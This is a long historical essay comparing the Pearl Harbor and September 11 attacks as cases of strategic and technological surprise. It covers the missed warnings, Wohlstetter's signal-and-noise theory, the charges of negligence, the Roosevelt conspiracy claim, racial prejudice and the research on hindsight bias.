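# Pearl Harbor, 9/11 and the Forgetting of Warnings: Historical Analogies for Technological Surprise

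## The two attacks and the meaning of technological surprise

The attack on Pearl Harbor and the attacks of September 11, 2001 are the two events Americans most often cite when they argue that a country had warning of a catastrophe and did not act. On December 7, 1941, the Japanese navy bombed and torpedoed the US Pacific Fleet at its base in Hawaii. On September 11, 2001, members of al-Qaeda, an Islamist organization based in Afghanistan, hijacked four airliners and flew three of them into the World Trade Center in New York and the Pentagon, the US military headquarters outside Washington. Each attack took the United States into a war and led Congress to reorganize parts of the government. Both are now often compared to other dangers, lately including artificial intelligence. How well such a comparison holds depends partly on what kind of surprise each attack was, and "surprise" can mean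 several things.

### December 7, 1941

By 1941 Japan had been fighting in China for four years. *The Failure of Imagination* (Dower, 2010) recounts that Japan's leaders believed they could not break the stalemate there without the raw materials of Southeast Asia, and that their position was getting worse by the day. The US fleet threatened any move south. President Franklin Roosevelt had kept it in Hawaii rather than California since 1940, hoping to deter Japan. The Japanese navy decided to cripple the fleet first.

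The attack began at 7:55 on a Sunday morning, when more than 300 aircraft from six carriers reached Oahu. Japanese diplomats were still negotiating in Washington, and an hour after the first bombs fell they handed the secretary of state a note that contained no hint of war. The Joint Committee on the Investigation of the Pearl Harbor Attack (1946), which Congress set up after the war, counted 3,435 American casualties, dead and wounded, in less than two hours. It also listed 188 aircraft, eight battleships, three light cruisers and four other vessels as lost or badly damaged. Japan lost fewer than 100 men, 29 aircraft and five midget submarines, and its carriers withdrew undetected.

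Much of the damage was temporary. Six of the eight battleships returned to service, according to *Pearl Harbor, 7 December 1941*, an account by the director of the Navy's history office (Cox, 2021). The Japanese had not planned to destroy the repair yards, the fuel stores or the submarine base, because most of their leaders expected a war too short for these to matter. The two American carriers then in the mid-Pacific were away delivering aircraft to Midway and Wake Island. Congress declared war on Japan the day after the attack, and Germany declared war on the United States three days later. By December 17 both commanders in Hawaii, Admiral Husband Kimmel and General Walter Short, had lost their posts.

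### September 11, 2001

Osama bin Laden, the leader of al-Qaeda, agreed to what the group called the "planes operation" in late 1998 or early 1999. The 9/11 Commission, which investigated the attacks for Congress and the president, traced the idea to Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who claimed that his original plan used ten aircraft. In the end, nineteen men hijacked four flights bound for California, with one trained pilot in each team. They carried small knives, box cutters and cans of Mace or pepper spray, and said they had bombs, which were probably fake.

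On each plane they seized the cockpit and forced passengers to the rear. American Airlines Flight 11 hit the North Tower of the World Trade Center at 8:46, United Airlines Flight 175 hit the South Tower at 9:03, and American Airlines Flight 77 hit the Pentagon at 9:37. Both towers had collapsed within 102 minutes of the first impact. The fourth plane, United Airlines Flight 93, had left Newark more than 25 minutes late, so both towers were already burning when the hijackers attacked the crew at 9:28, and passengers who telephoned their families learned of it. They voted on whether to rush the hijackers and began their assault at 9:57. The hijackers crashed the plane into a Pennsylvania field at about 10:03, about twenty minutes' flying time from Washington, where they had meant to hit the Capitol or the White House.

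The 9/11 attacks killed nearly 3,000 people, most of them civilians. The United States went to war in Afghanistan the following month. Congress widened the government's surveillance powers in the USA PATRIOT Act and created the Department of Homeland Security in 2002.

### The inquiries

The government began investigating Pearl Harbor eleven days after the attack and did not finish until 1946. NSA's *Doing It Until We Got It Right* (2023), a short history by the US signals intelligence agency, counts eight inquiries, which reached different conclusions. The first, under Supreme Court Justice Owen Roberts, found Kimmel and Short guilty of dereliction of duty. In 1944 a naval court cleared Kimmel and blamed his superior in Washington, while an army board censured the Army's chief of staff, General George Marshall. American codebreakers had been reading Japan's diplomatic messages, but wartime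 secrecy kept much of that evidence from the public and out of the early hearings, which is partly why the inquiries disagreed.

The congressional committee was the last and largest of the eight investigations. Its ten members, six Democrats and four Republicans, sat for 70 days, heard 43 witnesses and compiled a record of some ten million words. Eight of them signed the majority report, which put the ultimate responsibility on Japan. According to the U.S. Senate Historical Office's *Joint Committee on the Investigation of the Pearl Harbor Attack*, the majority charged American officers with "errors of judgment and not derelictions of duty" and rejected the theory that Roosevelt had tricked Japan into attacking. Two Republican senators refused to sign and called the record far from complete. In 1953, one of Kimmel's lawyers wrote to him that "Pearl Harbor never dies, and no living person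 has seen the end of it."

The 9/11 Commission worked under easier conditions. Congress and the president created it in November 2002, with five Republicans and five Democrats, and it reported in July 2004 without a dissenting vote. It interviewed more than 1,200 people in ten countries and reviewed 2.5 million pages of documents. The 9/11 Commission's *Preface* (2004) states that its aim was not to assign individual blame. That choice probably helped the commissioners agree. It also shaped their findings, which described faults within and between agencies, whereas the first Pearl Harbor inquiry had blamed two individuals.

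Both inquiries led to new institutions. The National Security Act of 1947 adopted some of the joint committee's recommendations, put the armed services under a single secretary of defense and created the Central Intelligence Agency. After the 9/11 Commission reported, Congress placed a director of national intelligence over the intelligence agencies. The political scientist Robert Farley, in 19FortyFive's *Pearl Harbor and 9/11*, calls the changes after 2001 mostly cosmetic compared with those of 1947. The creation of a new cabinet department, Homeland Security, is hard to reconcile with that view, though the basic structure of 1947 did survive.

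### How the two attacks became a pair

Commentators were comparing the attacks of September 11 to Pearl Harbor before the day was over. The anthropologist White collected early examples in *Pearl Harbor and September 11*. Tom Brokaw told NBC's viewers that day that this was the most serious attack on the country since Pearl Harbor. Senator John Warner spoke of "our second Pearl Harbor" and Senator Chuck Hagel of "this generation's Pearl Harbor." Chris Patten, the European Union's commissioner for external relations, made the same comparison. *Time* titled its special issue "Day of Infamy," after the phrase Roosevelt used when he asked Congress to declare war.

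White says this happened so quickly because Americans already knew the story, in which an attack comes out of nowhere, causes terrible destruction, and a united nation strikes back. The story gave people a way to understand the events while it was still unclear who was responsible and what they wanted. Others objected almost as quickly. A reader of Japanese ancestry wrote to the *Honolulu Advertiser* that Pearl Harbor had been a military strike on a military target and that the new attack was far worse. *Another Pearl Harbor?* (2001), in the historians' magazine Origins, pointed out that the enemy in 1941 was obvious and that war had a clear end, and that few Americans could expect the same this time.

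These early remarks concerned the violence of the blow and the likelihood of war, not warnings. The idea that both attacks had been foreseeable came later, and the 9/11 Commission gave it a slogan when it wrote that the 2001 attacks "were a shock, but they should not have come as a surprise."

### Kinds of surprise

People who study surprise would want to distinguish between the kinds that the Commission's phrase groups together. A *strategic surprise* is an attack or development that a government's basic assumptions had led it not to expect. Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026), in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, a paper for the Hoover Institution, give four tests for identifying one: who caused it, who was surprised, how much it disrupted, and whether it called for a major response. The person surprised must be a policymaker. Policymakers can be surprised even after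 a warning, because it came too early, seemed improbable or did not suit their plans.

Under the fourth test, a surprise becomes strategic when leaders respond to it in a big way. Langan Riekhof and Lin concede the awkward consequence that leaders partly decide, after the fact, which surprises were strategic.

A *technological surprise* is harm or disadvantage from a capability, or from a use of a known capability, that the victim had not prepared for. It can happen even when someone in the victim's government knew all about the capability.

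Two other terms are often confused with these. A *black swan*, in the sense that Nassim Nicholas Taleb made popular, is an event that nothing in past experience would have led a reasonable person to expect. A *predictable surprise* is one that people foresaw but those in charge did not address. Neither attack was a black swan. Japan had opened its war with Russia in 1904 with a surprise torpedo attack on a fleet at anchor, and Islamist terrorists had already tried to bring down the World Trade Center with a truck bomb in 1993. It is harder to say whether either attack was a predictable surprise, because that depends on how specific the warnings were and what officials could have done about them.

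Langan Riekhof and Lin sort the strategic surprises of military history into four classes:

| Class | Some of their examples |
|---|---|
| Surprise attack | Pearl Harbor, September 11, the 1973 Arab-Israeli War, the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023 |
| New or newly acquired capability | Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, India's nuclear tests in 1998 |
| New use of existing weapons | Kamikaze planes, roadside bombs in Iraq, small drones in Ukraine |
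| Uncharacteristic or unexpected behavior | Sputnik, the Arab Spring, the absence of Iraqi weapons of mass destruction |

Both attacks belong to the first class, but that is not very informative, because the class covers only the unexpected place and time of an attack, not how the attackers managed it. The second and third classes distinguish a capability that the victim did not think the enemy had from a familiar tool used for an unfamiliar purpose. Pearl Harbor mostly involved the former, and September 11 almost entirely the latter.

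### Pearl Harbor as a new capability

Before 1941, navies already had carrier aircraft and the idea of using them against ships in port. On the night of November 11, 1940, about twenty British biplanes from the carrier *Illustrious* attacked the Italian fleet in its harbor at Taranto. The port had nets, barrage balloons and hundreds of anti-aircraft guns. According to Comando Supremo, a site on Italian military history, eleven of the planes carried torpedoes, and five torpedoes hit three battleships, one of which never sailed again. Any navy could read about the attack, and according to the U.S. Naval Institute, British officers who visited Pearl Harbor the next summer warned that the same thing could happen there.

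Pearl Harbor's shallow water seemed to protect it. A torpedo dropped from an aircraft plunges before it levels off, and if the water is too shallow it buries itself in the mud. In February 1941 the Navy Department told its commands to assume that an attacker needed at least 75 feet of water. Pearl Harbor had about 40. The Navy Department's *Exhibit No. 19 (Hart Inquiry)* (1941), a letter sent that June, withdrew the assurance. It explained that newer torpedoes made much shallower dives and that nobody could now assume a large ship at anchor was safe. But it added that an attack was "much more likely" in 60 feet or more, and that the British had mostly dropped their torpedoes at Taranto in 78 to 90 feet. An officer in Hawaii could find in the letter both a correct warning and a reason to think it did not apply to Pearl Harbor.

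In 1939, before Taranto, torpedoes dropped in a Japanese fleet exercise stuck in the bottom of a bay, and Japanese engineers began working on the problem. The Pearl Harbor Aviation Museum (2015) describes how they solved it. In the summer of 1941, pilots tried flying at only 33 feet and 100 knots, with wheels and flaps down, but the torpedoes still dived to about 66 feet, twice as deep as the plan allowed.

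The main obstacle was that the torpedo could roll in the air. A torpedo has horizontal rudders at the tail that can pitch its nose up as it enters the water and cut the dive short, but only if it is upright. If it has rolled onto its side, they swing it off course, and if it has turned over completely, they drive it down. The engineers' solution, ready only in late 1941, was a pair of small metal side fins that a gyroscope turned in opposite directions to correct any roll. The fins worked underwater but were too small to control roll in the air, so the engineers fitted them with wooden covers that had thirty times the area and snapped off on impact. The torpedo now hit the water upright, with its rudders set to bring it up at once.

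The first of these torpedoes reached the attack force around the beginning of November. In a final trial with three crews, two torpedoes ran properly and the third stuck in the mud. The carrier *Akagi* had to stay behind for the last batch and joined the other ships only two days before they sailed for Hawaii. After the attack, American investigators recovered fragments and credited the torpedoes' success to the wrong part, a set of large wooden tail fins that the Japanese had been using since about 1937. Many histories have repeated the mistake.

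The other novelty was that Japan launched the strike from six carriers at once, which it had never done before, even in practice. American officers assumed that Japanese carriers would operate singly, as their own did. They also assumed that Japanese torpedoes, like American ones, could not run in such shallow water. Kimmel therefore expected bombs, which might damage a battleship but would sink one only with luck. Cox judges that the first dozen or so torpedo planes did most of the damage, while 49 high-level bombers scored only seven or eight hits on the battleships, including the one that blew up the *Arizona*.

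So the capability was new only in a limited sense. Its principle was public, its last component was a month old, and much of what surrounded it was in plain view. A good part of the surprise came from Americans underestimating Japan. Dower notes that the Zero fighter, better than any American equivalent, had been in combat over China since August 1940, and that Japan was building military aircraft at more than twice the rate the Americans estimated.

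### September 11 as a new use

The hijackers of 2001 used no secret technology. Airliners, knives and flying lessons were available to the public, and the explosive was the planes' fuel, up to 11,400 gallons in each. The new element was the combination of hijacking and suicide, which American aviation security did not provide for.

*We Have Some Planes*, the opening chapter of the 9/11 Commission's report, describes checkpoint metal detectors with a setting meant to catch anything with the metal content of a small handgun. A computer system, or in two cases a suspicious airline agent, picked out ten of the nineteen hijackers for extra screening of their checked luggage. Airlines generally held such luggage back until they had confirmed that the passenger was on board, a precaution that works against a bomber who wants to live.

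The plans for responding to a hijacking in progress had the same flaw. They were based on the assumptions that the pilot would report the hijacking, that the plane would stay visible to controllers and that there would be time to pass a request up to the office of the secretary of defense. A fighter would then follow five miles behind and watch. Military planners had held exercises on terrorists using aircraft as weapons, but they assumed the planes would come from abroad, which would leave time to intercept them. On September 11, the air defense sector had nine minutes' notice before the first plane crashed, the longest it got for any of the four.

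This form of surprise wears off quickly once the victims recognize it. The passengers on the first three planes had good reason to sit still, because hijackers had usually wanted hostages. Those on Flight 93 had learned otherwise within about an hour of the first crash, and they stopped the plane from reaching Washington. At Pearl Harbor, by contrast, knowing how the Japanese torpedoes worked would not have saved a battleship already in their path.

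The two forms also call for different precautions. To guard against a new capability, a government has to watch what its rivals are building and doubt its own estimate of what they can do. A new use of a familiar technology may leave no laboratory to watch, so the government has to look for unquestioned assumptions in its own procedures. Langan Riekhof and Lin suspect that the second problem will be larger in future, and the cheap hobby drones that now drop grenades in Ukraine give their view some support.

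### Sputnik

Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, is a useful test of these definitions because it lacks nearly everything people associate with the two attacks. The Soviet Union launched it on October 4, 1957. It harmed nobody, and the project was not secret. Both the American and Soviet governments had announced in the summer of 1955 that they intended to launch satellites during the International Geophysical Year, a research program that ran through 1957 and 1958.

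It still shocked Americans. Langan Riekhof and Lin say the surprise was that a country Americans thought backward had got there first, so they class it as unexpected behavior. Americans had heard the announcement but discounted it because of who was making it, a mistake similar to the one about the torpedoes.

Sputnik still counts as a technological surprise, but only because the definition includes disadvantage as well as harm. A rocket that could lift a satellite into orbit could also carry a nuclear warhead to an American city, and the United States had nothing comparable ready. When it first tried to launch a satellite that December, the rocket blew up on the launch pad.

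The episode also supports the idea that leaders have some choice over what becomes strategic. President Dwight Eisenhower told reporters five days after the launch that the satellite did not raise his apprehensions. Congress and the newspapers disagreed, and their view prevailed. In 1958 the Defense Department set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency, now DARPA, to pursue advanced military technology. Congress created NASA, the civilian space agency, that July. In September it passed the National Defense Education Act, which committed about a billion dollars over four years to student loans, graduate fellowships and the teaching of science, mathematics and foreign languages.

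## What was known before Pearl Harbor

In late November 1941 the Navy Department expected Japan to attack within days, but not in Hawaii. Intelligence officers distinguish *strategic warning*, which is notice that an attack is likely but not when, where or how, from *tactical warning*, which is specific enough in time, place or method to act on directly. American officials had strategic warning of war with Japan for most of the year. Whether they also had tactical warning of the attack on Pearl Harbor depends on what the people who held each of the famous clues could reasonably have inferred from it.

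### The warnings in order

Two air commanders in Hawaii described the attack more than eight months before it came. On March 31, 1941, Major General Frederick Martin of the Army and Rear Admiral Patrick Bellinger of the Navy signed a *Joint estimate covering Joint Army and Navy air action* (1941). They judged that the most likely and most dangerous attack on Oahu would be an air attack launched from one or more carriers, which would probably approach within 300 miles. They wrote that a dawn attack would very probably be a complete surprise, and that Japan had never declared war before opening hostilities.

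But Martin and Bellinger were planning for a possible attack rather than predicting one, and they also considered attacks at dusk and by submarine. The obvious defense was to fly patrols every day in all directions, but with only about half their planes fit to fly, they could keep that up for only "a very short period." They ruled out daily patrols unless other intelligence narrowed down the date, so their strategic warning was of little use without a tactical one.

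General Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, saw the same danger that winter. On February 7 he wrote to Short that the real perils were sabotage and a surprise raid by air and submarine. In October 1944 he testified that, as far as he could recall, nobody had anticipated an attack on Hawaii. *Critical Period*, part of the Army board's report, presents the two statements as if one must be false. Both could be true, because Marshall may have stopped thinking about the danger by December.

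The best American source on Japan was MAGIC, the name for decoded Japanese diplomatic messages. According to the National WWII Museum's *US Intelligence Failures at Pearl Harbor*, American analysts broke PURPLE, the system that protected the most important messages, in the summer of 1940. Very few people saw the results. Johnson's *Every Cryptologist Should Know about Pearl Harbor*, a history written for NSA staff, lists Roosevelt, the secretaries of war and the navy, the head of Army intelligence and a handful of others. Each had a few minutes to read a message and then had to remember it, without files to check it against.

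On November 22, American codebreakers could read that Japan's foreign minister had told his ambassador in Washington to settle the negotiations by the 29th, after which "things are going automatically to happen." He did not say what would happen, and an invasion of British Malaya or the Dutch East Indies would have fitted his words as well as an attack on Pearl Harbor. A few months earlier, an invasion of Siberia would have fitted too. The official US Army history quotes a July estimate that expected Japan to move against Russia's maritime provinces.

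Kimmel received no PURPLE messages for about four months before late November. Ford (1991) adds in *The Primary Purpose of National Estimating* that Admiral Harold Stark, the chief of naval operations, mistakenly thought Kimmel could decode them in Hawaii. Short was not cleared to see them.

In the one message that did point to Pearl Harbor, sent in September, Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to divide the harbor into five areas and report which ships lay in each. The consulate used a lesser code that American codebreakers gave low priority, so nobody in Washington read the request until October. Officers there thought it was preparation for sabotage. It could also have been ordinary spying, since Japanese agents were sending detailed reports on other bases, including Clark Field in the Philippines. Johnson recounts that naval intelligence wanted to send the text to Kimmel and that Admiral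 Richmond Kelly Turner, the Navy's head of war plans, stopped them. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books, who otherwise defends Washington's decision to keep diplomatic messages from Kimmel, says it was wrong to withhold this one. That seems fair, since Kimmel was the person best placed to wonder why Tokyo wanted to know where each ship was moored.

On November 27 both services sent warnings to Hawaii. *Pearl Harbor Warnings*, from OLLI at George Mason University, reprints both texts. The Navy's warning began, "This dispatch is to be considered a war warning." It reported that talks with Japan had ceased and that an aggressive move was likely within days, and it listed the probable targets as the Philippines, Thailand, the Kra Peninsula (the narrow neck of land leading to Malaya) and possibly Borneo. Japan did land troops on the Kra Peninsula and bomb the Philippines, as the warning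 had forecast, within a day of attacking Hawaii. But the list did not include Hawaii, so an admiral there who trusted it would have expected the attack to come thousands of miles to the west.

The Army's message gave Short conflicting instructions. He was to carry out reconnaissance, avoid alarming civilians, let Japan commit the first overt act, and report what he had done. He replied that he had alerted his department against sabotage, and Marshall did not tell him this was not enough. Short had his aircraft parked in rows so that they could be guarded more easily, which made them more vulnerable to bombing. On the day the Army sent its message, Stanley Hornbeck, one of the State Department's chief experts on East Asia, wrote that he would give odds of five to one against war with Japan by December 15.

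On December 3 the Navy Department told its commanders that Japan had ordered its posts in Hong Kong, Singapore, Batavia (now Jakarta), Manila, Washington and London to destroy most of their codes. This was a strong sign of war, but Japan would also have done this if it were about to attack British and Dutch colonies and expected the United States to break off relations. Honolulu was not on the list, but the FBI saw staff at the Japanese consulate there burning papers on December 6, according to a Hoover Institution article comparing the attack with September 11.

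Meanwhile, Kimmel's staff had lost track of the Japanese carriers. The codebreakers in Hawaii could not read the main Japanese naval code, JN-25, so they followed ships by their radio call signs. Japan normally changed these every six months, but it changed them on November 1 and again on December 1. Edwin Layton, Kimmel's intelligence officer, concluded that some carriers were moving south with the fleet and that the rest were in home waters, waiting to join them. He was wrong about the second group, but their radio silence was consistent with being in port.

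Two more warnings came on the morning of the attack. Between 6:33 and 6:45 the destroyer *Ward* and a patrol plane sank a small submarine off the harbor entrance. According to Time's *How Pearl Harbor Happened*, a summary of the Roberts inquiry's findings, the report reached naval headquarters at 7:12, which was 43 minutes before the attack. Kimmel later testified that there had been many false reports of submarines and that he waited for confirmation. Yet Martin and Bellinger had written in March that a single submarine attack might indicate an undiscovered force with a carrier, and had proposed holding fighters ready until a search ruled out such a force.

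At about 7:02 two Army privates at the Opana radar station, in northern Oahu, detected a large group of aircraft roughly 130 miles to the north. The lieutenant who took their call knew that American B-17 bombers were due from California that morning and told them not to worry. The B-17s arrived during the attack.

Marshall had by then decided to send Hawaii one more warning. The Army's radio circuit was down, so the officer responsible sent it through Western Union, a commercial telegraph company, although the Navy's circuits were working. Short received the telegram after the attack was over.

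### Signals and noise

The standard explanation of how so many warnings failed comes from Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian at the RAND Corporation, a research organization that worked for the Air Force. According to RAND's *Roberta Wohlstetter* (2019), the Pentagon at first classified her study, so for a time she could not read her own research. The study appeared in 1962 as *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* and won the Bancroft Prize, a leading award for American history.

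Wohlstetter borrowed two words from communications engineering. A *signal* is a piece of information that points to the event that is really coming. *Noise* is the irrelevant, misleading or competing information that surrounds the signals. Her argument has four premises:

1. Signals of the attack were present, and in quantity.
2. Noise surrounded them, much of it good evidence for other conclusions, such as a Japanese advance to the south or into Siberia.
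3. People picked out the signals that fitted what they already expected.
4. No one held the whole picture. Several agencies each had some of the pieces, and bureaucracy and secrecy kept them from putting these together.

Capable people acting in good faith could therefore have missed the attack, and the fact that it seems obvious in hindsight is weak evidence that it was obvious beforehand. Wohlstetter concluded that governments must plan for uncertainty rather than hope that better intelligence will remove it.

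The second and third premises fit the record well. The officers who read the request for ship positions as sabotage were already worried about sabotage, and those who placed the missing carriers near Japan already expected a southern campaign. The fourth premise is also right, though the dispersal was more deliberate than it implies. Turner chose to keep the ship-position message from Kimmel. Army intelligence had opposed a central agency in April 1941, when its chief wrote that one might be "calamitous" for the War Department.

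Before Pearl Harbor, the United States had abundant signals of war but rather few of an attack on Hawaii. Wohlstetter wrote, in a line that a CIA reviewer quoted with approval, "Never before have we had so complete an intelligence picture of the enemy." That was true of Japan's diplomacy, but she wrote before the American and British governments began releasing their wartime intercepts in 1977. Johnson, who surveyed the histories that followed, points out that MAGIC, the decrypted diplomatic traffic, contained no direct military information, and that the naval messages, which did, stayed unread until 1942. Layton believed that more work on JN-25, the Japanese naval code, might have revealed the attack in time. Some of the failure was therefore due to a lack of information, which Wohlstetter's theory tends to play down.

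The economist Thomas Schelling wrote the book's foreword, and SKMurphy (2018), a business consultancy's blog, reprints much of it. Schelling put more weight on expectations than on noise. "Rarely has a government been more expectant," he wrote. "We just expected wrong." In his account, a contingency that planners have not considered seriously looks strange to them, so they think it improbable and see no need to consider it seriously. This reasoning is circular, and it involves no estimate of probability.

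Schelling also pointed out that the attack looked unlikely mainly because war with the United States looked unlikely. Once Japan had decided on that war, striking the fleet first was hardly reckless. The fleet was in Hawaii to deter Japan, but Schelling remarked that "a fine deterrent can make a superb target." American planners should therefore have estimated separately how likely war was and how likely a raid on Hawaii would be if war came. By late November, many officials had raised their estimate of the first without revisiting the second.

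One problem with his account is that such a raid was somewhat familiar to the Navy. Its carrier aircraft repeatedly surprised Pearl Harbor in exercises between the wars, and a Japanese author described one of these mock raids in a book published in 1933. Kimmel's war plans officer nevertheless assured him that there would "never" be an air attack. Officers could picture American carriers raiding Pearl Harbor but found it hard to picture Japanese carriers doing the same.

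### Negligence in Hawaii

A simpler explanation is that Kimmel and Short failed to do their jobs. The Roberts inquiry said so within weeks, and the historian Gordon Prange, who spent decades on the subject, later made the most careful case for it. He argued that Washington had also made mistakes, but that it had given the commanders in Hawaii the main responsibility for defending the base and had told them enough, even without MAGIC, to alarm anyone. National Geographic (2016) presents Steve Twomey's book on the twelve days before the attack. Twomey also blames incompetent leadership and thinks the disaster was easily preventable.

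In the ten days after the war warnings, the two commanders did not meet to discuss what the warnings meant, and neither knew the alert status of the other's forces. Army planes needed to be ready to fly only at four hours' notice, the lowest level on the readiness scale that Martin and Bellinger had drawn up in March.

The case for Kimmel and Short is also substantial. Washington sent them a forecast of attack elsewhere and withheld the one message about their own harbor. According to a U.S. Navy history, Kimmel's successor, Admiral Chester Nimitz, reviewed Kimmel's plan for defending ships in port against aircraft and kept it unchanged. Virtually every carrier strike of the war, whether American, Japanese or British, surprised its target, according to the same history, so a more vigilant commander might well have been surprised too.

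Negligence probably explains the damage better than it explains the surprise. If fighters had been on short notice and commanders had responded promptly to the *Ward*'s report, the defenders could have shot down more of the attackers even if no one had predicted the attack. This is compatible with Wohlstetter's argument, which is about why nobody predicted it.

### The claim that Roosevelt knew

Others have argued that someone did predict the attack and kept quiet. The historian Charles Beard wrote in 1948 that Roosevelt had maneuvered Japan into firing the first shot. A few years later, the Georgetown historian Charles Tansill went further and suggested that Roosevelt had deliberately let the attack happen. John Toland gives the most developed version in *Infamy* (1982). In his account, Roosevelt knew that the Japanese fleet was approaching and told only a few advisers, because if warned,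 Kimmel would have sent out patrols, the Japanese would have turned back, and there would have been no war.

Toland's most striking witness was a naval reservist, whom he called Seaman Z. In November 1941, while working in a San Francisco office, he had plotted the bearings of mysterious radio signals in the northern Pacific, and he later assumed that they came from the Japanese carriers. When naval cryptologists interviewed him, he could not say where the bearings had come from or how anyone had identified the signals as Japanese. Toland also revived the "winds" message. Tokyo had arranged to announce a break in relations by inserting a phrase such as "east wind rain" into weather broadcasts, and Captain Laurance Safford, who had run the Navy's codebreaking unit, insisted that the Navy had intercepted the phrase days before the attack. Other witnesses disagreed, and no one has found a copy.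 Even a genuine message would have indicated only a crisis with the United States, not where Japan would strike.

Most historians reject the theory that Roosevelt knew about the attack in advance, mainly because they can find no way he could have known. The diplomatic messages did not mention the attack force, and American codebreakers could not yet read the naval ones. The British historian John Costello suggested that Britain had read them and warned Roosevelt, but he was speculating about files that the British government had not released.

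The supposed conspirators' actions are also hard to explain if they knew the attack was coming. They sent Hawaii a war warning on November 27 and tried to send another on the morning of the attack. According to an admiral who was there, Navy Secretary Frank Knox's first remark when he reached Hawaii afterward was that no one in Washington had expected it, not even Turner. Roosevelt also did not need a defenseless fleet to get a war. Japan was about to bomb the Philippines, which were American territory, and an attack on Pearl Harbor would have been grounds for war even if the fleet had been alert.

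The conspiracy theory survives partly because officials in Washington did withhold information from Kimmel and Short, and wartime secrecy concealed this for years. In the historian Robert Ferrell's explanation, which involves no plot, the intercepts went to so many important people that "everybody's business" became "nobody's business," and no one evaluated them carefully.

### Prejudice about Japan

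Racial prejudice is another possible explanation for why officers who had rehearsed a carrier raid did not expect one from Japan. In *Rewind and Reconnoiter*, Nafrada and Caddell (2024) repeat their 2021 argument that some American intelligence officers understood Japanese forces well, but too few of them held important posts. They argue that an ethnocentric consensus left forces on Oahu guarding against saboteurs instead of a long-range strike.

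Ford collects a good deal of evidence that Americans underestimated the Japanese, some of it openly racist. Fletcher Pratt, a well-known writer on naval affairs, reported in 1939 that all observers considered the Japanese incompetent aviators, and repeated a theory that inner-ear defects spoiled their balance. Officers in East Asia sent home accurate reports on the Zero fighter and a powerful new ship-launched torpedo, but Navy headquarters shelved them because it thought such weapons were beyond Japanese ability. Kimmel told a lawyer for one of the inquiries, using a racial insult, that he had never thought the Japanese could "pull off such an attack, so far from home."

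In *Pearl Harbor: Estimating Then and Now*, an article for CIA officers, Northridge treats the stereotype as the main cause of the surprise. Northridge, who had lived in China under Japanese occupation, stresses how much contrary evidence was available. Foreign military observers had watched the Japanese army fight around Shanghai and were impressed. He says a gentler stereotype also did harm. Thousands of American tourists had come home from cheap tours of Japan convinced that people so courteous could not be planning anything terrible.

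Prejudice could also make a threat seem larger. According to a Time article on the consequences of the attack, Americans had spread conspiracy theories for four decades that Japanese immigrants were disloyal. An officer who believed both that Japanese pilots were inept and that Japanese residents were disloyal would have guarded his planes against sabotage by residents and left them exposed to air attack, which is roughly what Short did.

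Still, the explanation has limits. Martin and Bellinger wrote that, without better information, they had to assume Japanese planes were at least as good as their own. Washington thought Japan capable of taking on Britain, the Netherlands and perhaps the United States in the Philippines, all within days. Many analysts also misjudged how Japan's leaders weighed their choices. They reasoned that Japan could not win a long war against a much larger economy and would therefore not start one. People can make that mistake even about an opponent they respect. Northridge suggests that the stereotype he describes could count as a particular kind of noise. It fits at least as well into Wohlstetter's third premise, because it helps explain where the wrong expectations came from.

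### Hindsight bias

All of these explanations rely on people who looked back at the clues already knowing about the attack. *Hindsight bias* is the tendency to overrate how predictable an outcome was once it is known. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff first measured it in the 1970s, and in *Hindsight bias*, a later introduction to this work, he names Wohlstetter's book as a strong influence.

In the first experiment of *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003), Fischhoff gave Israeli students a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as a British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Each student assigned probabilities totaling 100 percent to four possible outcomes. One group received only the passage. Four other groups received the same passage with a final sentence saying which outcome had really happened, but this sentence was false for three of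 them.

Students who did not know the result gave a British victory a 33.8 percent chance on average, while those who believed the British had won gave it 57.2 percent. Those who believed the Gurkhas had won gave a Gurkha victory 38.4 percent, compared with 21.3 percent among students who did not know the result. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events. In every one, people who had been given an outcome rated it as more likely than those who had not, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

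The students also rated how much each fact in the passage mattered, on a seven-point scale. One fact was that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. In one of the groups tested, believing that Britain had won made this fact seem more important. Students who thought Britain had won rated it 5.78, compared with 4.11 for those who thought the Gurkhas had won and 4.28 for those who were given no result.

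Telling people to ignore the outcome hardly helped. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked students to answer as if they did not know what had happened, and the average gain was still 9.2 points. In a third, he asked them to guess the answers of other students who did not know, and the gain was 8.7 points. This last task resembles that of an investigator deciding what Kimmel should have seen.

Later attempts to repeat Fischhoff's experiments have had mixed results, so the size of the bias is less certain than their fame suggests. Chen and colleagues, in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021), repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found a medium-sized effect of 0.60 standard deviations. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, also lists two failed attempts, from 2024 and 2025.

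Someone reading a list of missed signals already knows the outcome, like the students in Fischhoff's experiments who got the extra sentence. But those experiments gave all the students the same passage, whereas someone who compiles a list of warnings chooses the facts, already knowing which ones to choose. Wohlstetter observed in a 1965 paper that accounts of Pearl Harbor lose the noise first, which leaves the signals unnaturally clear. Northridge, for instance, describes a professor who said publicly on December 5 that Japan would probably attack that weekend and raid Hawaii as a diversion. The prediction is impressive, but nobody has compiled the predictions of professors who expected something else.

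A list of signals cannot by itself show that an attack was foreseeable. One would also need to know how often similar signs had appeared without an attack, and how many signs the same archives contain of a Japanese invasion of Siberia, which never happened. Even allowing for hindsight bias, leaving aircraft on four hours' notice after a war warning was a poor decision given the information available at the time.

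Harold Ford, a former CIA officer, compiled probably the most persuasive list of what was known, in a fictional intelligence estimate dated December 4, 1941. Ford says that no such estimate existed, and the system for producing them dates only from 1950. In his version, most of the agencies judge an early attack on American targets unlikely, while a minority sees at least an even chance that Japan will attack the Philippines and Hawaii. The minority cites twelve pieces of evidence and seven inferences, including the code burning, Japan's missing carriers and the estimate by Martin and Bellinger. Ford says that each of these was known to some American officer at the time, but that there was no mechanism for bringing them together.

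This is an excellent illustration of Wohlstetter's fourth premise, but it is weaker as evidence that pooling the information would have prevented the surprise. Ford wrote out the minority's case in full and replaced the majority's with an ellipsis, although he acknowledges that a complete estimate would have contained many pieces of evidence for the majority's view. He also doubts that the people in charge would have listened. Colonel Rufus Bratton, the Army intelligence officer who had done most to piece the intercepts together, had predicted that war would begin on November 30. When it did not, he lost much of his credibility a week before the attack.

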